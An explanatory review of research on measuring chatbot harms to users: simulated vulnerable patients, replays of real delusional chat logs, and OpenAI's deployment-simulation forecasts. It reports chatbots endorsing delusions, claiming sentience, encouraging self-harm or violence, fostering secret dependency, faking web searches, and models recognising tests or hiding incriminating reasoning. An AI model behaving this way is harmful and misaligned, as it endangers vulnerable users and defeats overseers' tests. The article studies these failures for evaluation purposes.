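*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of pressure on chatbots. GPT-5.2 created and played 50 virtual patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. Under static pressure, the patient followed an escalation plan fixed in advance. Under adaptive pressure, a planner planned the next message to exploit any sign of weakness in the chatbot's last reply. A conversation ended as soon as the chatbot crossed a boundary defined in the patient's profile.

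About 87% of conversations ended in a breach under static pressure, which followed a fixed plan, and 88% did under adaptive pressure. The first breach came at turn 9.2 on average under static pressure and at turn 4.6 under adaptive pressure. In this experiment, adapting the pressure mostly exposed the same failures in fewer turns.

One virtual patient was a 29-year-old father, newly sober and distrustful of doctors, who wanted the chatbot to be his private sponsor. Gemini eventually agreed to a strict nightly arrangement that would stay "just between you and me". Gemini could not keep that promise, and the arrangement might have drawn a real user further from human help.

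A chatbot can have a breach rate near 90% even if most of its replies stay within the boundary. If each reply had an independent 10% chance of crossing it, 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one breach. The same chatbot would have a breach rate of 65% in a ten-turn test and 10% in a one-turn test, so breach rates from tests of different lengths are not comparable.

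Results also depend on what counts as a breach. About half of the breaches in *The Slow Drift of Support* were absolute reassurances, such as telling a patient that they would definitely be fine, and these were common with OCD patients. In SIM-VAIL, users with OCD and users who wanted reassurance received the least concerning replies. The two studies used different simulated patients and mostly different chatbots. Still, the simplest explanation for the difference is that *The Slow Drift of Support* treats any guarantee of safety as a failure, while SIM-VAIL's judge scores reassurance on a scale, depending on context.

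Simulated users can put heavy pressure on a model and still be believable. In SIM-VAIL, the doctors rated the simulated messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) runs simulated users against leading providers' current default models. Ten internal experts rated 86 of its conversations for realism and pressure. They found 81% somewhat or very realistic, and judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71%. Each of those users could exist, but a typical user is probably less insistent.

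### Why these rates are not forecasts

SIM-VAIL weights its 30 profiles equally, but real users are far from evenly spread across them. If half the simulated users in a test have psychosis and half are healthy, and a chatbot fails 60% of the first group and 1% of the second, the measured failure rate is 30.5%. If only 1 in 1,000 real conversations involves psychosis, the expected rate in use is 0.001 × 60% + 0.999 × 1%, or about 1.06%.

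A developer who knew how common each profile was could correct the weights. But the failure rate within each profile would still come from conversations in which an auditor was trying to elicit failures, while a real person with psychosis may mention a suspicion once and then ask for a recipe.

The tests could also understate some risks. Ten or 20 turns is short compared with months of daily use, and 30 profiles can't cover every culture, age or mixture of symptoms. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through developers' programming interfaces, without the system prompts, memory and safety filters of the consumer products. Filters would probably make a product safer than the model tested, but memory could make it less safe by carrying a false belief from one chat to the next.

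Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because real patients are much more varied than simulated ones. The transcripts do show that these failures can happen, but it's doubtful that the measured rate is a minimum, because an adversarial auditor could easily push it above the real one. Cheng and colleagues are more cautious and say that their results do not estimate risk in the real population.

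### Comparing simulated users with real ones

A direct check requires real conversations with the same system, and neither mental health study had them. The Brazilian bank Nubank had them for a customer-service chatbot that handles card deliveries. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 simulated ones, spread evenly over four versions of the chatbot that the bank had used. Two of the authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator.

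The simulated customers wrote far more than the real ones:

| Share of conversations in which the customer wrote | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words in total | 22.4% | 89.0% |
| At least 200 words in total | 14.9% | 0.1% |
| At most two messages | 16.4% | 36.8% |
| At least eight messages | 25.2% | 10.6% |

People who confide in a chatbot presumably write more than people who have lost a bank card, so these figures don't apply directly to them. But if simulated users generally talk for too long, tests will exaggerate any fault that gets worse as a conversation goes on.

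Seven experts at the bank also tried to tell real conversations from simulated ones. They correctly identified 42 of 50 real conversations and 35 of 50 simulated ones, mistaking the other 15 for real. Their overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulations were often recognisable.

Nubank mainly wanted to know which version of its chatbot was best, and the simulator was better at ranking the versions than at estimating how badly they failed. It correctly identified the best and worst of the four versions but swapped the middle two. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random ordering of four would do at least as well one time in six. The worst version had a failure score of 0.556 with simulated customers and 0.437 with real ones. A simpler simulator, which just prompted a language model to act as a customer, ranked the best version last.

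The bank then used simulation to choose new versions and tested two of them on customers. The first raised the share of cases resolved without human help by 4.9 percentage points over the old chatbot, and customers were much more willing to recommend it. It also handled a wider range of requests, so these gains can't all be credited to simulation. The second, which ran on a different model, raised the share of cases resolved by a further 8.8 points. Alcobaça and colleagues don't report live tests of any version that failed the simulated screening, so we can't tell how many good versions it rejected.

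A developer can't ethically run the same live comparison on people with psychosis, but it could compare its simulated users with the chat logs of people who have already had such conversations.

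## Replaying the chat logs of people who developed delusions

Developers hold the logs of most conversations in which users have become deluded, so outside researchers have to ask the users for copies. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The paper examined delusional spirals, which are stretches of conversation in which the user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs.

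Some participants answered a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Allan Brooks, who had been through a delusional spiral with ChatGPT himself, helped with introductions. The support group had received 350 cases by March 2026, according to Futurism, so the 19 participants are a small fraction even of the people who came forward.

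Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Two participants account for almost half of the messages. Pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel, were a main theme in nine of the logs, and so was the AI's sentience. One user fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

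### How the researchers coded the messages

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot explaining away evidence against a shared belief. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each message from 0 to 10 for each behaviour, using the three previous messages as context. The cutoff for a match was 7 for most behaviours and 9 for the rest.

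To check the judge, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three of them labelling each message. The judge agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, but half of these messages were ones it had already flagged, which are much rarer in an ordinary log. In the other half, drawn at random, the judge flagged 49 messages. The researchers agreed with 19 of those flags and found 6 cases that the judge had missed. The judge therefore counted about twice as many cases as the researchers did, so its frequencies are probably too high.

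### What the conversations had in common

In an average participant's log, the chatbot praised or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages, and in 37.5% it attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. It endorsed a delusion in 29% of its messages and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21%. Users endorsed delusions in about 15% of their messages. Moore and colleagues didn't compare these logs with those of unharmed users, so it isn't clear how unusual these rates are, and GPT-4o may have praised all its users this often.

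All 19 users wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it would claim sentience were 3.9 times as high. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation continued for more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position in a conversation. Romance may keep people talking, but a user who is already attached will probably talk for longer anyway, and a long conversation has more time to turn romantic.

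The researchers manually checked every user message the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement.

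These figures are the study's most alarming but also among its least certain. Only three participants wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones. The judge was also poor at recognising dangerous replies. Human raters checked ten chatbot messages it had flagged as facilitating violence and ten it had flagged for self-harm, and agreed with three flags in each group.

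### What the logs can show about cause

Researchers can tell from a log whether and when a chatbot endorsed a false belief, but not whether the user would have stayed well without the chatbot. Moore and colleagues had no medical records and little information about the rest of the participants' lives. They had also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so they couldn't compare people who became deluded with people who had similar conversations and did not. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical article, uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link.

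Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of Delusion* that television and radio have long shaped the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Using the same 19 people's logs, they examined whether a chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict (known as Granger causality). A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

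In this model, each delusional message adds some influence, which then fades turn by turn. A user's message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user started weaker but faded more slowly, and it was the larger of the two after a little over two turns. The chatbot's messages affected its own later ones for even longer, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. Averaged over the logs, this self-influence was almost three times as large as the chatbot's influence on the user.

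Prediction is still weaker evidence than an experiment, which would be unethical here. If a user opens a conversation about time travel, both sides may keep returning to it simply because it is the topic, and this persistence could look like influence in the model's results. The judge's input for each message also included the preceding messages, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike.

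Mehta and colleagues conclude that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after it has written something harmful. A test that starts from an empty conversation can check this only if the chatbot writes something harmful during the test, whereas a replayed log of a real conversation already contains the harmful messages.

### How DelusionEval works

*DelusionEval*, which Moore and others released in August 2026, applies prefix replay to the logs of 18 of these people:

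1. The researchers cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they selected up to 50 windows in which the original chatbot had clearly shown that behaviour, and checked the selection by hand. This produced 589 different conversation histories.
2. At each user message in a window, the model under test receives the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply.
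3. A judge, GPT-5.1, scores the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. The reply then plays no further part, because the next prompt contains what the original chatbot wrote.

Each behaviour has its own cutoff score, and a model's rate for that behaviour is the share of all its replies that score at or above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and the model's replies to the ten user messages in one window score 2, 8, 3, 9, 1, 7, 4, 0, 6 and 2. Three of those replies reach the cutoff. If a second window has five user messages and none of the replies reaches 7, the model's rate is 3 out of 15, or 20%. The replies that scored 6 and 0 have the same effect on the rate because both are below the cutoff.

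In one of the real windows, a user reminded the chatbot of a promise to make it feel things. GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it doesn't have feelings in the human sense and scored 0 for misrepresenting its sentience. The larger GPT-5.4 replied that this "may be the most important thing anyone has said to me" and scored 10.

Fourteen of the behaviours count against a model, and two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, count in its favour. Some of the fourteen are only mild risk factors. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano scored a 10 for positive affirmation, which counts as sycophancy, because it congratulated a user on 30 days of sobriety.

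The judge, GPT-5.1, had an accuracy of 79.8% against human labels, close to the 77.9% of the Gemini judge in the earlier study. It may have been lenient towards GPT-5.4 because OpenAI developed both. But it found high rates of delusional behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are also OpenAI models, so leniency is unlikely to explain much of GPT-5.4's good result.

### Which models did better

GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. This category combines four behaviours: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the model lacks, and using metaphysical themes such as awakening or emergence. The metaphysical themes accounted for most of GPT-5.4's total, appearing in 41.1% of its replies in the windows chosen for them. Endorsing a delusion is probably the most worrying of the four behaviours, and GPT-5.4 did so in only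 1.2% of replies, a far greater improvement on GPT-4o than the combined figures show.

| Share of replies | Delusional behaviour, all four kinds | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 37.4% |
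| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.0% | 5.7% |

Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better. GPT-4o did worse on delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4 Mini, at 11.2%, did better than both the larger and the smaller model in its family. All of these models were available by May 2026, and later ones may differ.

Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering lowered its rate by 2.6 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. In its reasoning text, one large Qwen model frequently justified a harmful reply as creative writing or role-play, which suggests why more reasoning may not help.

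The small Qwen model had the lowest rate of delusional behaviour in the table, but it discouraged self-harm in only 5.7% of replies. A developer who looked only at harmful behaviours would have considered it one of the safest models.

### What a longer history does

The main test gives a model at most 20 messages of history, but many of the participants' conversations were far longer. The researchers therefore added earlier messages from the same conversation and retested GPT-5.4. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional behaviour also became more common.

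GPT-5.4 might have been imitating the original chatbot, since a longer history can contain more of that chatbot's bad replies. To check this, the researchers used a regression that held constant the share of earlier replies showing the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and 6 in expressions of attachment, and a fall of about 4 points in discouraging harm. There was no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

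The self-harm result is based on windows from just six participants, and only those with 350 earlier messages could enter the longer test. Part of the rise could therefore reflect differences between people who have very long conversations and people who don't.

Other studies also find that conversation history affects how models respond, but not always in the same direction. In Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, a researcher played Lee, a fictional user whom 404 Media describes as having depression, dissociation and social withdrawal. The accumulated conversation revealed differences between the five models tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but only GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. Developers can't assume that a model that does well with short histories will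 do well with long ones, or that every model gets worse as the history grows.

### The effect of choosing the worst conversations

In the selected windows, 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, but its rate was 50.3% when the researchers reran it on the same windows. The researchers had chosen the windows for their bad replies, so the lower rate is not good evidence that GPT-4o had improved.

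Suppose a chatbot gives a bad reply half the time, at random. From many windows of ten replies, a researcher keeps only those with at least eight bad ones. On average, about 82% of the replies in those windows will be bad. If the researcher reruns the chatbot on them, about 50% of the new replies will be bad, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Every model in DelusionEval had a lower rate of delusional behaviour than the original transcripts. However, the windows come largely from situations in which GPT-4o had already failed, so even an equally bad model would look better than the transcripts. The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, but it is still somewhat biased because a newer model may have weaknesses that these users never came across.

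The gap may also exist because ChatGPT had a system prompt and could carry memories between conversations, while the replay had neither. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* ran 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 and found large differences in behaviour between the chat interface and the programming interface that automated tests use. If the product made GPT-4o worse, that is a more worrying explanation, because DelusionEval underestimates how badly models behave in real use. The selection effect and the missing product features would both lower the rerun's score, and the published results aren't enough to tell them apart.

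The sample also limits the results. Participants contributed between 3 and 99 windows each, although leaving out any one participant did not reverse any of the main comparisons between models. According to the description accompanying the data, the sample does not represent the population. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) lets other researchers apply for the data, which they can also use to test automatic detectors.

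### What the user would have said next

Suppose a user claims to have discovered a way to see into the future, and the original chatbot calls it a breakthrough. In the replay, a newer model points out an error in the physics. The real user might have checked the calculation, argued, or left for a more agreeable chatbot. DelusionEval can't show which the user would have done, because the next prompt returns to the original conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its replay experiments, whose results hold only for the recorded user messages.

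Replay can make a model look worse than it is. If the model had corrected the user's physics at the start, the conversation might never have reached the twentieth message, in which the user is planning to notify a space agency. But replay can also make a model look better than it is, because the model's own small failures never accumulate, and Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot's earlier messages contribute most to sustaining a delusional spiral.

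Even the ranking of models can depend on the earlier replies in the conversations they continue. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) took five real role-playing conversations, kept the users' messages fixed, and rewrote the character's replies in a good and a poor version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro when both continued the good version, but below it when both continued the poor one. The study measured role-play quality, not safety, but the earlier replies could also affect rankings in DelusionEval, where every history contains bad replies.

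A reply that scores well might not help the person, either. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective, so a blunt correction could pass the test and still leave the user just as convinced. They suggest training simulated users on real logs, so that the user's messages would change in response to the model's. Such a simulation would need to reproduce how people react when a chatbot disagrees with them. Mehta and colleagues modelled only the effect of messages that endorsed delusions, and left refusals and corrections to future work.

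## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

DelusionEval replays conversations that had already gone badly, so developers can't use its rates to estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. That estimate requires a representative sample of conversations, which developers can draw from their own traffic. OpenAI does this in deployment simulation, which applies prefix replay to a random sample of recent conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarises the method, and Williams and colleagues report the full study.

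### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't already track.
4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that an LLM judge will use for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
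5. After release, the same judge scores the model's replies to real users, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

Unlike a red-teaming score, a forecast can turn out to be wrong after launch. Keeping the judge's instructions the same matters because OpenAI could otherwise mistake a change in the judge for a change in the model.

The forecast is still only of what the judge will flag. For rare behaviours, many of those flags could be false alarms.

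Williams and colleagues tested the procedure on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and inventing web search results. Two are close to interaction harms. "Mental Health" covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "Emotional Reliance" covers replies that encourage harmful dependency or exclusivity.

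The sample leaves out some conversations that could matter for these two. It covers the Thinking versions of the models, which reason before they answer, but not the Instant versions. It also excludes Temporary Chats and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may well choose those options for their most private conversations.

### What the simulation predicted well

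Before launching a model, a developer first wants to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's existing adversarial tests, which use real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases, versus 54% for the adversarial tests.

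There were only 13 such cases. Simulation got 12 right and the adversarial prompts got 7. Three of the adversarial prompts' six failures were on extremist content, where the prompts had elicited no violations from any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7. If smaller changes count too, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial prompts in 16, or 17 and 16 of 24 without extremism.

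It's fair to count a test that detects nothing as a failure, and simulation correctly predicted the direction of all three changes in extremist content. But for the other behaviours, simulation's advantage is much less certain than the headline percentages make it look.

Simulation also forecasts the rate itself. The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. If the real rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. Most of the 60 forecasts, which covered 20 behaviours in each of three models, were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5.

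The forecasts correlated at 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some behaviours are common in every model and others are always rare. For GPT-5.4, reusing GPT-5.2's rates would have done almost as well as the forecasts. The correlations, calculated from the published rates, are about 0.87 and 0.88 respectively.

An audit of simulated replies would have found a new misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", before GPT-5.1 was released. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI knows of no other significant new misalignment in this traffic, so it's hard to say how often the audit would miss one.

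### Where the forecasts failed

The hardest baseline to beat was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would forecast better than this baseline, and the results did not support it. Simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
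|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current pipeline.

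The forecasts for the two behaviours closest to interaction harms also failed. Both predicted a slight improvement on GPT-5.2, but both behaviours became more common in the new model. The mental health forecast rests on only about half a dozen flagged replies, so chance could explain that error. Chance is unlikely to explain the error for emotional reliance. The new model encouraged it three times as often as predicted, and two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2 did.

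The overall result depends partly on the scoring rule. If the forecast rate is p, and the judge flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. A forecast therefore scores badly if it makes the actual count surprising. Common behaviours dominate the average. The bad forecast for fabricated facts counted more than 400 times as heavily against simulation as the one for mental health. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have beaten the baseline on average, but without its success on lying about tools it would have lost by much more. Two large and opposite results therefore decided most of a comparison that nominally covered 20 behaviours.

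The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a baseline that predicts no change. Simulation had a smaller error than this baseline for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Doing better on large changes is a strength, since those matter most. But a developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change a lot, so it can't trust the forecast only for those.

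To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the replay environment. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect replay environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

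That is encouraging, because OpenAI can improve its replay environment more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The hardest part is imitating tools such as web search, whose results change. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. A third model then tried to identify the real run in pairs of one real and one simulated run. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

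The timing of the forecasts also affects how much they prove. OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before release. It then improved the pipeline and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Nobody could have adjusted the new forecasts to fit those rates, but they came too late to inform the launch.

The original forecasts did not support the claim that simulation predicts better than assuming unchanged rates or using adversarial prompts (p = 0.13 for the second comparison). In the final analysis, simulation did better than adversarial prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because the analysis includes corrections they made after seeing the results. One correction went against their own method, because they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7,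 which had made the baseline look worse.

### Forecasts published at launch

OpenAI has also published forecasts in its system cards but has not always been able to check them. In April 2026, it estimated that its judge would flag about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies for harassment, and warned that the pipeline was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) then reported that the pipeline had changed too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, so OpenAI did not complete the fifth step of its own method for that model.

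For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that 8.6 replies per 100,000 would be flagged for harassment, less than a sixth of its earlier figure for GPT-5.5. Yet it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop probably came from changes in measurement. A reader who compared the figures in the two system cards would wrongly conclude that the model had become much safer.

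For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that biases affecting both would largely cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed replies on mental health would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. It used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing several behaviours at once, which can produce about one false alarm for every ten behaviours even if nothing has changed.

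The decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's self-harm score with simulated users does not contradict these forecasts, because simulated users put more pressure on the model than average traffic does. OpenAI describes simulation as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.

### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and OpenAI noted in March 2026 that it had already influenced some test results. Replaying real conversations should reduce the problem, because the model sees what an ordinary user wrote.

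Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by giving transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, often because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated replays as tests, so the replays looked about as natural as real use.

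A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. Explicit reasoning about being tested appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in tests for misaligned behaviour, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as how a grader might view the answer, appeared in 62% to 76% of cases in those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. In simulated deployments, both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

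In that experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues another model's replies. The GPT-5.4 results suggest that this makes little difference. The forecast rate at which GPT-5.4 would mention being in an evaluation was 2.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 2.2.

The traditional tests in the comparison covered mathematics, coding, cheating on tasks and scheming. None used a simulated vulnerable user, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot would realise that an auditor like SIM-VAIL's was testing it. Searching a model's reasoning also works only if the model writes down what affects its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this method may be becoming less reliable.

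### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can sample OpenAI's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether outsiders could make similar forecasts from WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its contributors received free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

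The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. In the main study, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. Predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better on a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

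An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to distinguish common faults from rare ones, but could easily miss a doubling of a particular fault. Auditors also can't see most models' full reasoning. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behaviours slightly, from 3.6 to 4.0. Errors were about 37 times as large for behaviours associated with agents and tools as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains few tasks involving agents or tools.

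A public dataset allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (correlation 0.97). This is surprising, since Petri is designed to find serious and unusual failures, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. The rankings may agree because both mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts. An OpenAI model as judge might also favour other OpenAI models.

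WildChat is a poor source for studying interaction harms. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who know strangers will read their chats are also less likely to confide in a chatbot, so the dataset probably contains few conversations in which dependence or delusion develops.

### Faults too rare to appear in the sample

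Even OpenAI's own sample is too small to reliably catch some rare faults. A random sample of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10 million. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, OpenAI would need to replay about 30 million conversations. In its experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

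Such faults can still affect many people. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had just one conversation a week, a fault that appears in 1 in 10 million conversations would occur about 50 times a week.

One solution is to replay more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correct the measured rate for the oversampling. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 contains signs of a crisis, and that the fault occurs only in those. Its rate among them is then 1 in 10,000, so a million of these conversations would contain about 100 cases. Dividing the measured rate by 1,000 would give the rate for all traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. However, OpenAI would have to search a billion conversations to find a million with signs of a crisis, and it would miss any faults in other conversations.

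### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Another solution is to study near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt at this from Anthropic, starts from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability of a query, p, is the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour in question. If 3 of 1,000 sampled replies to a query contain dangerous instructions, p is about 0.003. A test that samples one reply per query would almost certainly record that query as safe, even though its p shows some risk.

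The aim is to use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast the highest value among many more queries. Jones and colleagues first convert each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century, suggests a simple pattern for the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for large ψ

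log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a and b are constants and a is negative. Let Q be the score that only 1 query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

−log n = aQ + b

Q = −(log n + b)/a

Q therefore rises in a straight line with log n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger n, and convert the result back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

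Take a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries in which the top 1% have a p of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 0.01. For simplicity, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to ten:

| Number of queries, n | Score exceeded by 1 query in n | Corresponding p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 0.13 |

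Each tenfold increase in n adds about 0.41 to the score. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about 13% of the time, compared with about 1% for the riskiest query in the test. Small changes in the few values behind the forecast can change it substantially. If the top-0.1% value were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 0.13 to about 0.04.

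Risk can also build up without any single bad query. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, by combining measured and extrapolated values.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on deliberate misuse. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

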